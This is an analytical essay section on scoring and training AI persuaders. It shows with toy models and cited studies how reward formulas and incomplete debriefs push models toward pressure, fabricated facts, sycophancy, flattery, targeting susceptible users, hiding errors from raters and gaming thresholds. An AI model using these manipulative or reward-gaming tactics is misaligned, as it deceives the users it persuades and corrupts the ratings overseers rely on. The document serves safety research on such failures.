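A sensible arrangement for persuaders is to have a panel of likely users agree on the wording and the lowest acceptable threshold. An independent reviewer would raise that threshold where the stakes are high or users are vulnerable. Both should decide before anyone sees the ratings. The developer could then make the threshold stricter but not looser.

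## What a persuader would learn from each formula

A formula can rank finished persuaders sensibly and still reward bad behaviour once a training process starts pushing the score up. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a persuader can apply any amount of pressure, p, from 0 to 1. At 0 it only presents evidence, and at 1 it uses every tactic it has, including guilt, false urgency and made-up facts. Pressure makes users hold the new belief more firmly but approve less of the method:

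b = 0.4 + 0.5p

m = 0.9 − 0.8p

With no pressure, belief endorsement (b) is 0.4 and method endorsement (m) is 0.9. With full pressure, b is 0.9 and m is 0.1. Training would settle on the level of pressure that gives the highest score.

### With a complete debrief

In a weighted sum with weight w on b, raising p from 0 to 1 adds 0.5w through b and subtracts 0.8(1 − w) through m. These changes cancel out when w is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615. The best choice is no pressure below that weight and full pressure above it. Raising w from 0.61 to 0.62 would therefore cut m from 0.9 to 0.1.

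The jump is this sudden only because both ratings change linearly with pressure. If each increase in pressure raised b by less than the one before, as in b = 0.4 + 0.5√p, the best pressure would rise gradually with w. It would be about 0.10 at w = 0.5 and 0.53 at w = 0.7, and would reach 1 at about w = 0.76.

The product is 0.36 + 0.13p − 0.4p², which peaks at a p of about 0.16, where b is 0.48 and m is 0.77. The minimum peaks at a p of about 0.38, where both ratings are 0.59. That is more than twice as much pressure as at the product's peak, because b starts out lower than m, so the fall in m doesn't lower the minimum until the two are equal.

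With a gate that requires an m of at least 0.6, the best p is 0.375, which puts m exactly at the threshold.

### When the debrief misses most of the pressure

Now suppose the debrief reveals only a quarter of the pressure. Users object to just that quarter, so the measured m is 0.9 − 0.2p. The table shows how much pressure each formula would reward.

| Formula | Complete debrief | Debrief misses half | Debrief misses three-quarters |
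|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Gate on m at 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1 |

At full pressure, users report an m of 0.7, but they would give 0.1 if fully informed. The minimum is the last formula to favor high pressure, yet at a p of 0.71 the fully informed m would be only 0.33. The scores also rise as users are treated worse. The best equal-weight score rises from 0.65 with a complete debrief to 0.80 with the poor one, and the best product rises from 0.37 to 0.63. A designer watching the score would therefore think the persuader had improved.

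No formula can recover information that the debrief missed. Raising the gate from 0.6 to 0.825 would bring the pressure back down to 0.375, but a designer could only work out that threshold by knowing that the debrief had missed three-quarters of the pressure, and anyone who knew that could fix the debrief.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) supports this conclusion with a more general result about training on human ratings when the raters see only part of what an AI did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the raters aren't suspicious enough of a clean log, the assistant learns to hide its errors.

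Lang and colleagues compared the AI that looks best to such raters with the AI that really is best. They proved that when these differ, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate it more, on average, than they do the AI that really is best, and it looks better as a result. Overjustification means that it gives up real performance to stop raters from underestimating it. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see, and that raters tend to prefer whatever they believe is better. In the pressure model, the overestimate is the measured m minus the fully informed m, or 0.6p.

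Lang and colleagues also tested whether training could correct for the raters' blind spots when those were known exactly. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour in four toy experiments. The corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the other experiment, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings couldn't be used to tell the two apart.

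### What neither rating measures

Even a complete debrief leaves out some things that matter, such as how well the user now understands the topic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an AI with limited resources and a score covering only some of the things people value. They proved that if the score goes up whenever any measured quantity does, and the AI's choices settle down, every unmeasured quantity ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because the AI can raise its score by moving any resources still going to unmeasured things to measured ones.

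As stated, the theorem covers the sum and the product. The same reasoning extends to the minimum, because the persuader can use the freed resources to raise b and m together. It also extends to a gate, because the persuader can use those resources to raise b once m has passed the gate.

In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, a recommendation system is scored on advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not on content diversity or community well-being. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Early gains from training a persuader on b and m could be misleading in the same way. The theorem probably overstates the danger for persuaders, though. It assumes that the measured and unmeasured quantities compete for resources, whereas better understanding may help a belief survive the debrief and so raise b. Ratings also can't go above 1, so the incentive to take resources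 from everything else eventually disappears.

Adding more measures would not necessarily solve the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a score can match people's values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, and its values match people's for three of the four possible settings. The fourth causes a crash, which people value at 0 and the AI values at 1. An AI that searches hard enough for the highest value will choose the crash. The proof shows only that such scores exist, not how likely a designer is to end up with one. But it is a reason to worry more about the few conversations a score badly overrates than about its average accuracy.

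### Does pressure raise belief endorsement?

The pressure model assumes that b rises with pressure, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compared two sets of instructions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in experiments with 10,101 people. Both versions received a hidden goal, but one was told to use manipulative tactics and the other was told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, but the two changed people's beliefs at about the same rate. The more manipulative version did better on some measures in finance and health.

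People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, while belief change was more common when the AI disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and they were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar with 233 participants, who chose between one good option and three harmful ones in imaginary situations. In emotional dilemmas, 12.8% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with a neutral AI, compared with 42.3% when the AI had a hidden harmful aim. Giving the second AI a list of psychological tactics barely changed the rate (41.5%). In financial decisions, the rate was about 60% with or without the list. The list had mixed effects on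 how participants rated the options. Compared with the neutral AI, the manipulative AI raised ratings of the option it was pushing in financial tasks by 0.68 standard deviations with the list and 0.48 without it. In emotional dilemmas, it raised them by 0.34 with the list and 0.56 without. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial tasks, 28.9% of participants whose manipulative AI had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose AI didn't have it.

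Extra tactics don't reliably make an AI more persuasive, although they sometimes help. If pressure had no effect on b, b would stay at 0.4 in the model. The weighted sum and the product would be highest with no pressure. The gate would give the same score for any pressure p up to 0.375, and the minimum would do so for any p up to 0.625, so within those ranges neither would discourage pressure that achieves nothing.

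Both studies measured beliefs or choices before the debrief, whereas b is measured after it. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a debrief and rebuttal left belief in conspiracy theories lower than it was before the AI promoted them. If we represent this as b = 0.4 − 0.3p after a complete debrief, pressure lowers both ratings. Every formula then gives its highest score at p = 0, so the choice between a sum, a product and a gate hardly matters.

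This safeguard depends on the debrief too. Let r be the share of the pressure that the debrief reveals, and suppose that:

b = 0.4 + (0.5 − 0.8r)p

m = 0.9 − 0.8rp

If r is 1, b falls with pressure as before. If r is 0.25, b rises to 0.7 at full pressure while the measured m falls only to 0.7, and all four formulas in the table, including the minimum, give full pressure the highest score. Once r is above 0.625, b falls with pressure and none of the formulas rewards pressure. With these numbers, a designer would gain more from improving the debrief than from changing the formula.

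### Ways to raise belief endorsement

A persuader could also raise b without pressure, by arguing for conclusions that its users already want to accept. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports a related tendency in 11 AI models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI about a conflict became more convinced that they were in the right.

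Training on b would presumably push a persuader further in this direction. Assigning the conclusions in advance would help, but the persuader could still weaken them. If asked to convince a sceptical manager that a four-day week raises output, it could argue only that some firms might benefit, which the manager would happily stand by a month later.

A persuader can also tie the belief to the user's identity or to a public commitment, so that the user has more to lose by giving it up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They describe about 50 cases in which users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that the AI had validated. Users acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages, ending relationships and preparing public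 announcements, and most went on believing them.

The firmest believers may have been the most likely to act, so these cases don't show that acting on a belief made it harder to drop. But a persuader that got users to announce a new belief before the debrief would probably get a higher b. The tactic can be benign. A health coach might suggest that a smoker tell her family she has quit, and the smoker may later be grateful.

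A persuader could also put the most pressure on the users who are easiest to sway. In the financial tasks, Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift to a harmful option. There was weaker evidence of the same pattern among people who were unemployed or trusted AI more. Williams and colleagues have already observed a model learning to target susceptible simulated users.

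In the pressure model, an average can hide this well. Suppose half the users learn about all the pressure from the debrief and the other half miss three-quarters of it. If the persuader can tell them apart, the product rewards a p of 0.16 for the first half and full pressure for the second. The average measured m is then a respectable 0.735, but it would be 0.435 if every user were fully informed.

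### Ways to raise method endorsement

Flattery is the best-documented way to raise ratings that resemble m. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and were 13% more inclined to use the AI again. Because flattery can also raise b, it may increase an average of b and m more than an honest improvement in method would. Nobody has yet tested how much of the increase in m would remain after a debrief that pointed out the flattery.

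A persuader could also learn to seem balanced. It might raise two weak objections to its conclusion, answer them easily and leave out the strong one. The user would remember a fair discussion, and an audit that looked only for false claims would find none. It is an inference that a persuader would learn this, but people considered one-sided chatbots unbiased in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which suggests that the tactic could work.

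An honest persuader could overdo balance too. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a student who spends a whole hour with her adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps. A persuader worried about its m could fill the conversation with disclosures and caveats that make its fairness obvious but leave little room for the evidence.

The simplest way to score well is to agree with users instead of persuading them. A user who hears that she was right has little to object to and will stand by her view afterwards. If the score leaves out users who didn't change their minds, or counts them as neutral, the persuader can agree with everyone who resists and persuade only those who were ready to change their minds. Its joint endorsement rate among persuaded users would look excellent.

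Agreement of this kind is easy to produce. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, four sets of instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly push it towards wrong answers. The model finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic. Without pressure, all the versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions, so the sycophantic one was giving up answers it could otherwise get right.

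Something similar happened with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### Ways to exploit a gate

A gate on m gives no credit for raising m above the threshold, so training would tend to produce persuaders that barely meet it. With a threshold of 0.6, a persuader with an m of 0.60 and a b of 0.59 scores higher than one with an m of 0.95 and a b of 0.58.

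Random variation in the ratings changes this. Suppose the gate applies to each user's answer, and answers vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.15. A persuader that aims for exactly 0.6 would fail half the time, so it does better to aim higher. In the pressure model with a complete debrief, the best p falls from 0.375 to about 0.14 and the average m rises to 0.79. If the gate applies instead to the average of 100 users, which varies much less, the best m is only about 0.64. Gates on individual answers wrongly fail more conversations, but they give the persuader a stronger reason to treat users well.

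A gate on individual answers has a different weakness. Once a user is annoyed enough that her m will certainly fall below the threshold, her conversation will score zero whatever happens next, so the persuader loses nothing by pressing her harder. If there is a small chance that she will forgive the pressure, pressing could even raise the expected score. Under a sum or a product, treating her worse still lowers the score. Both points about gates come from calculation, not from experiments with persuaders.

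A gate on b can produce the opposite habit. The persuader would only need to raise each user's b to the threshold, perhaps by weakening the conclusion, and could then spend the rest of the conversation trying to be liked.

### When the persuader has changed the rater

All these exploits would be easier to deal with if someone unaffected by the conversation gave the ratings. But b and m come from the person the AI has just influenced, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* explains why this is a problem even when nothing is hidden.

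In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she keeps eating badly but ends up truly satisfied. A complete debrief might not change her answers, because she now sees nothing wrong with what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

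The paper uses "final reward" to mean judging everything by a person's final preferences, and argues that ordinary training on human ratings comes close to this standard. Raters compare responses after reading them, so an AI can gain by winning them over in any way that works. The same is true when people are asked for b and m after a conversation.

Having the person judge each moment as it happens doesn't solve the problem. The paper gives a numerical example in which an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The AI loses 100 points the first time it shows him the material, because he objects. After that he likes it, and the AI gains 100 points for each further exposure. In any conversation of more than two steps, the AI therefore scores higher by converting him.

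Relying on the person's initial preferences has its own problems. If Bob believes in conspiracies at the start, the AI would learn to keep him that way and draw him back whenever he starts to doubt. In another example, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that followed his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

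The paper compares eight such standards and finds that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the AI often can't do anything. The paper already assumes that the designer knows exactly what each version of the person prefers, so better surveys wouldn't be enough to fix these problems.

Two of its ideas could still improve a persuader's score. One is to compare users with how they would have developed without the AI. The designer could have a randomly chosen group skip the conversation and answer the same belief questions later, to see how many users would have reached the conclusion anyway. The other is to consult more than one version of the person. The designer could ask users before the conversation which methods of persuasion they would accept, and ask again afterwards. If a user ruled out emotional appeals beforehand but approves of them afterwards, her later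 m can't show whether the AI gave her a good reason to change her mind or wore down her standards.

### How people rate AI that distorts or agrees

Real ratings follow the pattern expected from Alice's case. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

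The ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. Approval was above average where the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. It was well below average where a user had acted on the AI's advice and the transcript contained signs of harm. In many of those cases, the user had sent a message drafted by the AI and almost immediately regretted sending it. Regretted actions would therefore lower b and m without any intervention by the designer, but false beliefs would lower them only if the debrief revealed that the beliefs were false.

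This evidence is limited because users chose which conversations to rate, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better response. In a related test with less worrying results, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model, which predicts the responses people would favour, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite harmful advice. This did not change the share of harmful responses much. Human approval may therefore neither discourage the behaviour nor strongly encourage it.

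In a more controlled comparison, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three contested topics, including the four-day week, with one of four versions of the same model. The version told to put accuracy first was also told to stay respectful and helpful, but its users rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version with no special instructions. After statistical adjustment, the gap in perceived respect between these two versions was 0.78 points, or about 0.2 on m's 0 to 1 scale.

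People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four versions, in 36% to 39% of discussions. The accurate version seemed to lower people's confidence more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the version with no special instructions. Correcting for the number of tests made this difference less certain. If people who feel less sure also give a lower b, an AI that challenges its users could score lower on both ratings.

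If a designer used these ratings as m, a strict gate would make things worse. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the accurate version's average ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust all fall between 0.66 and 0.69. A gate at 0.7 would reject the accurate version and pass the strongly sycophantic one, whose respect rating is 0.87 on the same scale.

However, neither of the two sycophantic versions was rated reliably higher than the version with no special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test questions. More flattery may therefore do little to raise the ratings of a persuader built from an ordinary chatbot, though its ratings could fall a good deal if it flattered people less.

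The study can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accurate version expressed it, because the instructions changed both. The accuracy figures also come from separate tests, so participants weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate AI. They rated respect, satisfaction and trust without seeing the instructions each version had received. If they had seen them, some might have thought better of the accurate version and worse of the sycophantic ones.

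## Using the score in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring what it did and making the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a persuader, one action is a whole conversation. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works in four steps:

1. The persuader holds several conversations from the same starting point, such as eight attempts to convince the same sceptical manager that a four-day week raises output.
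2. Each conversation gets a reward, which could be any of the composite scores.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call the result the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in conversations with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. Then it starts again with new groups.

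Four conversations with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Rewards of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 get the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

This procedure is hard to run with real users. Nobody can persuade the same manager eight times from the same starting point, and with eight different managers, a high reward may only mean that that manager was easy to convince. Debriefs are also slow. A run of 200 steps, with 16 topics per step and eight conversations per topic, needs 25,600 debriefed conversations, and each step has to wait for the ratings from the one before. If b is measured a week after the conversation, the run takes almost four years. In practice, a designer would have to train against simulated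 users and have another model predict b and m.

### Errors that predicted ratings add

To build a reward model for this score, a designer could debrief a few thousand real users and train a model to predict their b and m from the transcript, the debrief and what the users said beforehand. Nobody appears to have published such a predictor, but it could fail in the same ways as reward models for ordinary chat.

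The predictor may learn features that merely accompany good ratings. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a reward model's scores for its chat replies. On one test, its average reply doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). A version that also had a mild incentive to be brief scored slightly higher on that test, 92.8 against 90.6, with replies averaging 1,178 tokens. So most of the extra length had raised the reward without improving the replies. A predictor of m could similarly overrate caveats, apologies or compliments.

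Training also pushes the persuader towards conversations unlike any the predictor has seen. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) report that reward models can give high scores to wrong maths answers and to needless refusals. The usual precaution is to limit how far training can move the model from where it started. This makes training slower to find the reward model's mistakes but, as they point out, does not correct them.

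GRPO can magnify these mistakes. If eight conversations are equally good but their predicted scores differ because of error, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. Random errors mostly cancel out over many groups, but consistently scoring compliments too high keeps pushing the model toward them.

Predictions are usually averages, which causes a separate problem for gates. Suppose the predicted m for a conversation is 0.62, and real users' ratings would vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.15. A gate at 0.60 on the prediction passes the conversation, although about 45% of users would have rated it below the gate. Multiplying separate predictions of b and m is also unsafe, because the product ignores the correlation between the two ratings. It is better to train the predictor directly on the event that matters, such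 as whether the user's m passes the gate.

Finally, gaps in the debriefs carry over to the predictor. If the pilot users never learned that a prognosis was invented, a predictor trained on their ratings will learn that invented prognoses are acceptable. Even with perfect pilot debriefs, a predictor given only a new transcript cannot tell which claims in it are false, so a person or another model still has to check the facts of every training conversation.

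### A training run on persuasion

The closest experiment to a training run on this score is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026). Wei, Desai and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to persuade simulated jurors. They used trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. The trained model played the prosecutor and had three turns to argue for conviction. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and stated a probability of conviction after each turn.

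Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and any factual claim that went beyond the list counted as a fabrication. This made lying much easier to measure than in an open conversation. The same larger model also audited each conversation for 11 misaligned strategies. Some distort the facts, such as false information and misrepresentation. Others are coercive, such as threats or telling the juror what to believe.

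At first, the reward was the change in the juror's probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format. With stubborn jurors, who started at 0.1, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model, out of a possible 0.9. Fabrications rose more than fourfold, from about one per case to more than six after 100 training steps, and the number of different misaligned strategies per case rose by more than 25%. Both increases occurred despite instructions to the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. The trained models also fabricated more when they played an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had never trained on.

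Wei and colleagues looked for the reason in 8,800 conversations. After they adjusted for the case and the model, the strategies most strongly associated with a large belief shift included misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument was also associated with a large shift, so honest persuasion worked too, but the reward did not favor it.

They then changed the reward to:

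reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

Over 200 steps, misaligned strategies fell by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. Belief shift rose by 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 75% and 130% under the first reward. Most of that earlier gain apparently depended on tactics that the penalty discouraged, or else the models were slow to find honest replacements.

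Training the small models on clean demonstrations before reinforcement learning improved the trade-off. The researchers had the stronger GPT-5.4-mini argue some of the cases, kept 614 conversations in which the auditor found nothing wrong, and trained the small models to imitate them. After reinforcement learning with the same penalty, misaligned strategies had fallen by 72.1% for the 4B model and 60.5% for the 8B model, while belief shift had risen by 31.0% and 48.5%. When the reward was belief shift alone, the models soon went back to misaligned strategies despite the demonstrations. Demonstrations that each small model had produced itself gave little lasting benefit, even with the penalty.

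Wei and colleagues define aligned persuasion as maximising belief shift while keeping the model's alignment score at or above a set minimum. They trained with a penalty instead, which makes the reward a weighted sum, so a misaligned strategy still increases the reward if it adds more than 0.3 to belief shift. The auditor also marks each strategy only as present or absent, so once the model has invented one fact, inventing more adds no further penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion.

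The auditor's labels fill the role m would have in a composite score, but they don't match m closely. The list of strategies treats appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure and unconscious priming as acceptable, although many users would object to them after a debrief. But the paper's example of coercive language is "I urge you to update your belief", which plenty of users wouldn't mind. An auditor is probably less easily swayed than the person in the conversation. However, the same model audited the conversations during training and afterwards, so part of the measured improvement could come from the prosecutor learning what this auditor misses.

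There was no debrief either, so the juror's final probability is not b. A simulated juror may also respond to pressure quite differently from a person. Even so, the basic result carries over. A reward for changing minds, with no term for the method, can produce a great deal of lying within 100 steps.

A persuader can't be relied on to list its own false claims in the debrief. Wei and colleagues showed the models claims that the models themselves or their earlier versions had fabricated, and asked whether the claims were true. As training went on, the models accepted fabrications as true more often, and they did worse in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. After being taught to recognise fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

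### Sums drift towards the easier rating

Adding a second reward can also lower the score on the first. Li and colleagues' *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the source of the gate that gives a fair but unconvincing conversation partial credit, explains why with a model of two ways to answer a maths problem. In one example, a quick answer is always brief but correct only 10% of the time, while a careful answer is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity earn one point each, the quick answer averages 1.10 points and the careful answer 1.01.

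Li and colleagues proved, for an idealised version of GRPO, that this small difference leads the model to end up giving only quick answers, even if it starts out giving careful answers 45% of the time and quick ones 5% of the time. The result covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives more for one success than for none. The model ends up with quick answers because it can obtain one reward more reliably than the other.

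Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct reverses this. Suppose a correct answer earns half a point, or a full point if it is also brief, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The quick answer now averages 0.10 points and the careful one about 0.51, so training converges on careful answers.

Experiments by Li and colleagues supported this. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B for correctness alone, it solved 63.4% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. When they rewarded it with the sum, it solved 22.0%, and its replies shrank to nine tokens, containing only a guess. With conditional credit, it solved 58.1%, and its replies were 44% shorter than with the correctness-only reward.

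Giving brevity a weight of only 0.1 didn't help (21.3%), because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Suppose none of four users stands by the new belief (b), but two of them approve of the method (m). With a weight of 0.5 on m, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. With a weight of 0.1, they are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Either way, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. So whenever b is hard to achieve, a small weight on m doesn't stop the model from learning to pursue m as strongly as it would with a large one.

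The minimum also failed, with 21.9% of problems solved, even though it gives no reward for brevity alone. This is probably because the easiest way to be both brief and correct is to make a short guess that happens to be right. For persuaders with yes-or-no ratings, the average minimum is the joint endorsement rate, which is good for reporting but may be a poor reward. If few conversations earn both endorsements early in training, most groups provide no training signal, and the rest may reward luck, such as getting a user who already half agreed.

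Developers training a persuader should find out which rating is easier to raise. If 80% of pilot users approve of the method and 40% stand by the belief, training on the sum of the two ratings will probably push the persuader towards pleasant conversations that change nobody's mind. If the debriefs are poor and pressure easily raises the belief rating, b, training will push it towards pressure.

Making b conditional on m protects m, the rating the designer cares about most, but m may be the easier one to earn. In the maths experiments, the protected reward was the harder one. If m is easier, the persuader could collect partial credit for a pleasant conversation without earning b. This is a much safer failure than manipulation, and a larger λ, which gives b more weight, reduces the incentive for it. Raising λ from 1 to 4 cuts the credit for m alone from half the maximum score to a fifth.

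Two other differences limit the comparison with the maths example. A program can check whether a maths answer is correct, but b and m are both opinions. Conditional credit protects m only to the extent that the predicted m is accurate. The conflict between b and m may also be milder, because honest evidence will often earn both endorsements, whereas careful maths answers were seldom brief.

### Normalising the ratings separately

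Suppose one user stands by the belief but objects to the method, so (b, m) = (1, 0), and another approves of the method but drops the belief, so (b, m) = (0, 1). Adding b and m gives both conversations a score of 1. If they are the only two conversations in a group, GRPO gives both an advantage of zero, even though the AI might have invented a prognosis in the first and discussed the question fairly in the second.

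GRPO can also erase the difference between earning one endorsement and earning both. In a group of two conversations where one earns neither endorsement, that conversation gets an advantage of −0.71 and the other gets 0.71, whether the other earns one endorsement or both. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward collapse. Its method computes an advantage for each reward separately, adds them up and then rescales the totals across the whole batch of conversations. Before rescaling, the better conversation in this example gets 0.71 if it earns one endorsement and 1.41 if it earns both.

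A group of four shows what this does to the split cases:

| Conversation (b, m) | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| (1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| (0, 1) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| (0, 0) | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO now distinguishes approval of the method from endorsement of the belief, but it favours approval of the method only because approval was rarer in this group, not because anyone valued it more. If approval had been more common than endorsement, GDPO would have favoured the conversation with the objectionable method. When every conversation in the group is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the two sets of advantages cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO keeps the difference in a three-conversation group of this kind, but with equal weights each conversation's total advantage is still zero.

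In their experiments, GDPO usually did slightly better than GRPO. On one set of competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for correctness and for staying under a length limit scored 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO. When the length reward counted only for correct answers, GDPO reached 57.7% and GRPO 53.3%. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model went over the limit. Li and colleagues tested a close relative of GDPO without conditional credit, and the model collapsed into nine-token guesses, as it did with the plain sum. So separate normalisation seems useful when combined with conditional credit, but does not seem able to replace it.

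GDPO also has a problem late in training. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that once a model has mastered a reward, its ratings vary very little, and the remaining variation is mostly noise. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives this noise as much influence as real differences in the other reward. If nearly every conversation gets an m between 0.88 and 0.92, GDPO gives those tiny differences as much weight as the difference between a belief that survives the debrief and one that doesn't. *SAW* instead gives each reward a weight that shrinks as its ratings become more uniform, which slightly improved accuracy in most of the paper's tests. For a persuader, this would reduce the weight on m once m is uniformly high, so m also needs a gate.

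Summing first has the opposite weakness when b rises as m falls. Ratings of (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9) all add to 1.2, so an error of 0.02 in one prediction would decide which conversation the training favours. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason for using GDPO, since opposing rewards shrink the shared standard deviation, which amplifies the noise. Separate normalisation removes the amplification, but with equal weights it still can't rank these three conversations.

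### Multiplying instead of gating

Li, Lou and colleagues kept replies short by multiplying the quality reward, R, by a factor, S, that falls as the reply gets longer. If R can only be 0 or 1, the product is identical to a gate, because a failed reply gets 0 whatever its length and a successful one gets S. If R is continuous, the product works like a gradual gate, because length affects the reward more as quality rises.

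The researchers compared multiplication with addition and with hard gates. When they added a length penalty to the task reward, the model quickly shortened its replies and its task performance dropped badly, at every weight on length they tried. The hard gates applied the length penalty only when quality was above a threshold. At every threshold they tested on continuous chat rewards, quality fell below that of ordinary GRPO and replies became too short, which the researchers attribute to the sudden change in reward at the threshold. Multiplication matched ordinary GRPO on quality while controlling length.

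This favours a smooth rule for b and m, because predicted ratings are also continuous. But the evidence against hard gates is weaker here, because crossing the threshold in the length experiments triggered a penalty, so a slightly better reply could earn less. Crossing a gate on m unlocks credit instead, so a better method never lowers the reward.

The second factor was also very mild, reducing the reward for a reply of average length by only about 0.13% in the chat experiments. An m that can range from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the product far more. A model can also learn to produce replies that a predictor of m scores too highly, but it can't fake length, which is a simple count.

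### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had trouble with an added approval signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

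Standard tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the main reward. This can happen even if the reward's weight stays the same, because in GRPO a reward's influence also depends on how much it varies among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a designer adds an approval rating whose standard deviation is three times the main reward's. If the two are equally weighted and uncorrelated, approval accounts for 90% of the variance in the total reward.

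The case doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings were responsible. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. A thumbs-up is also a cruder signal than b or m, since users give it without a debrief and it could refer to anything in the reply. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Ratings after a debrief should be less vulnerable to this problem, but a model that predicts them from the transcript might still reward whatever pleased users at the time.

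### An order of steps for a training run

No experiment has tested this sequence as a whole. Each step responds to a problem described above.

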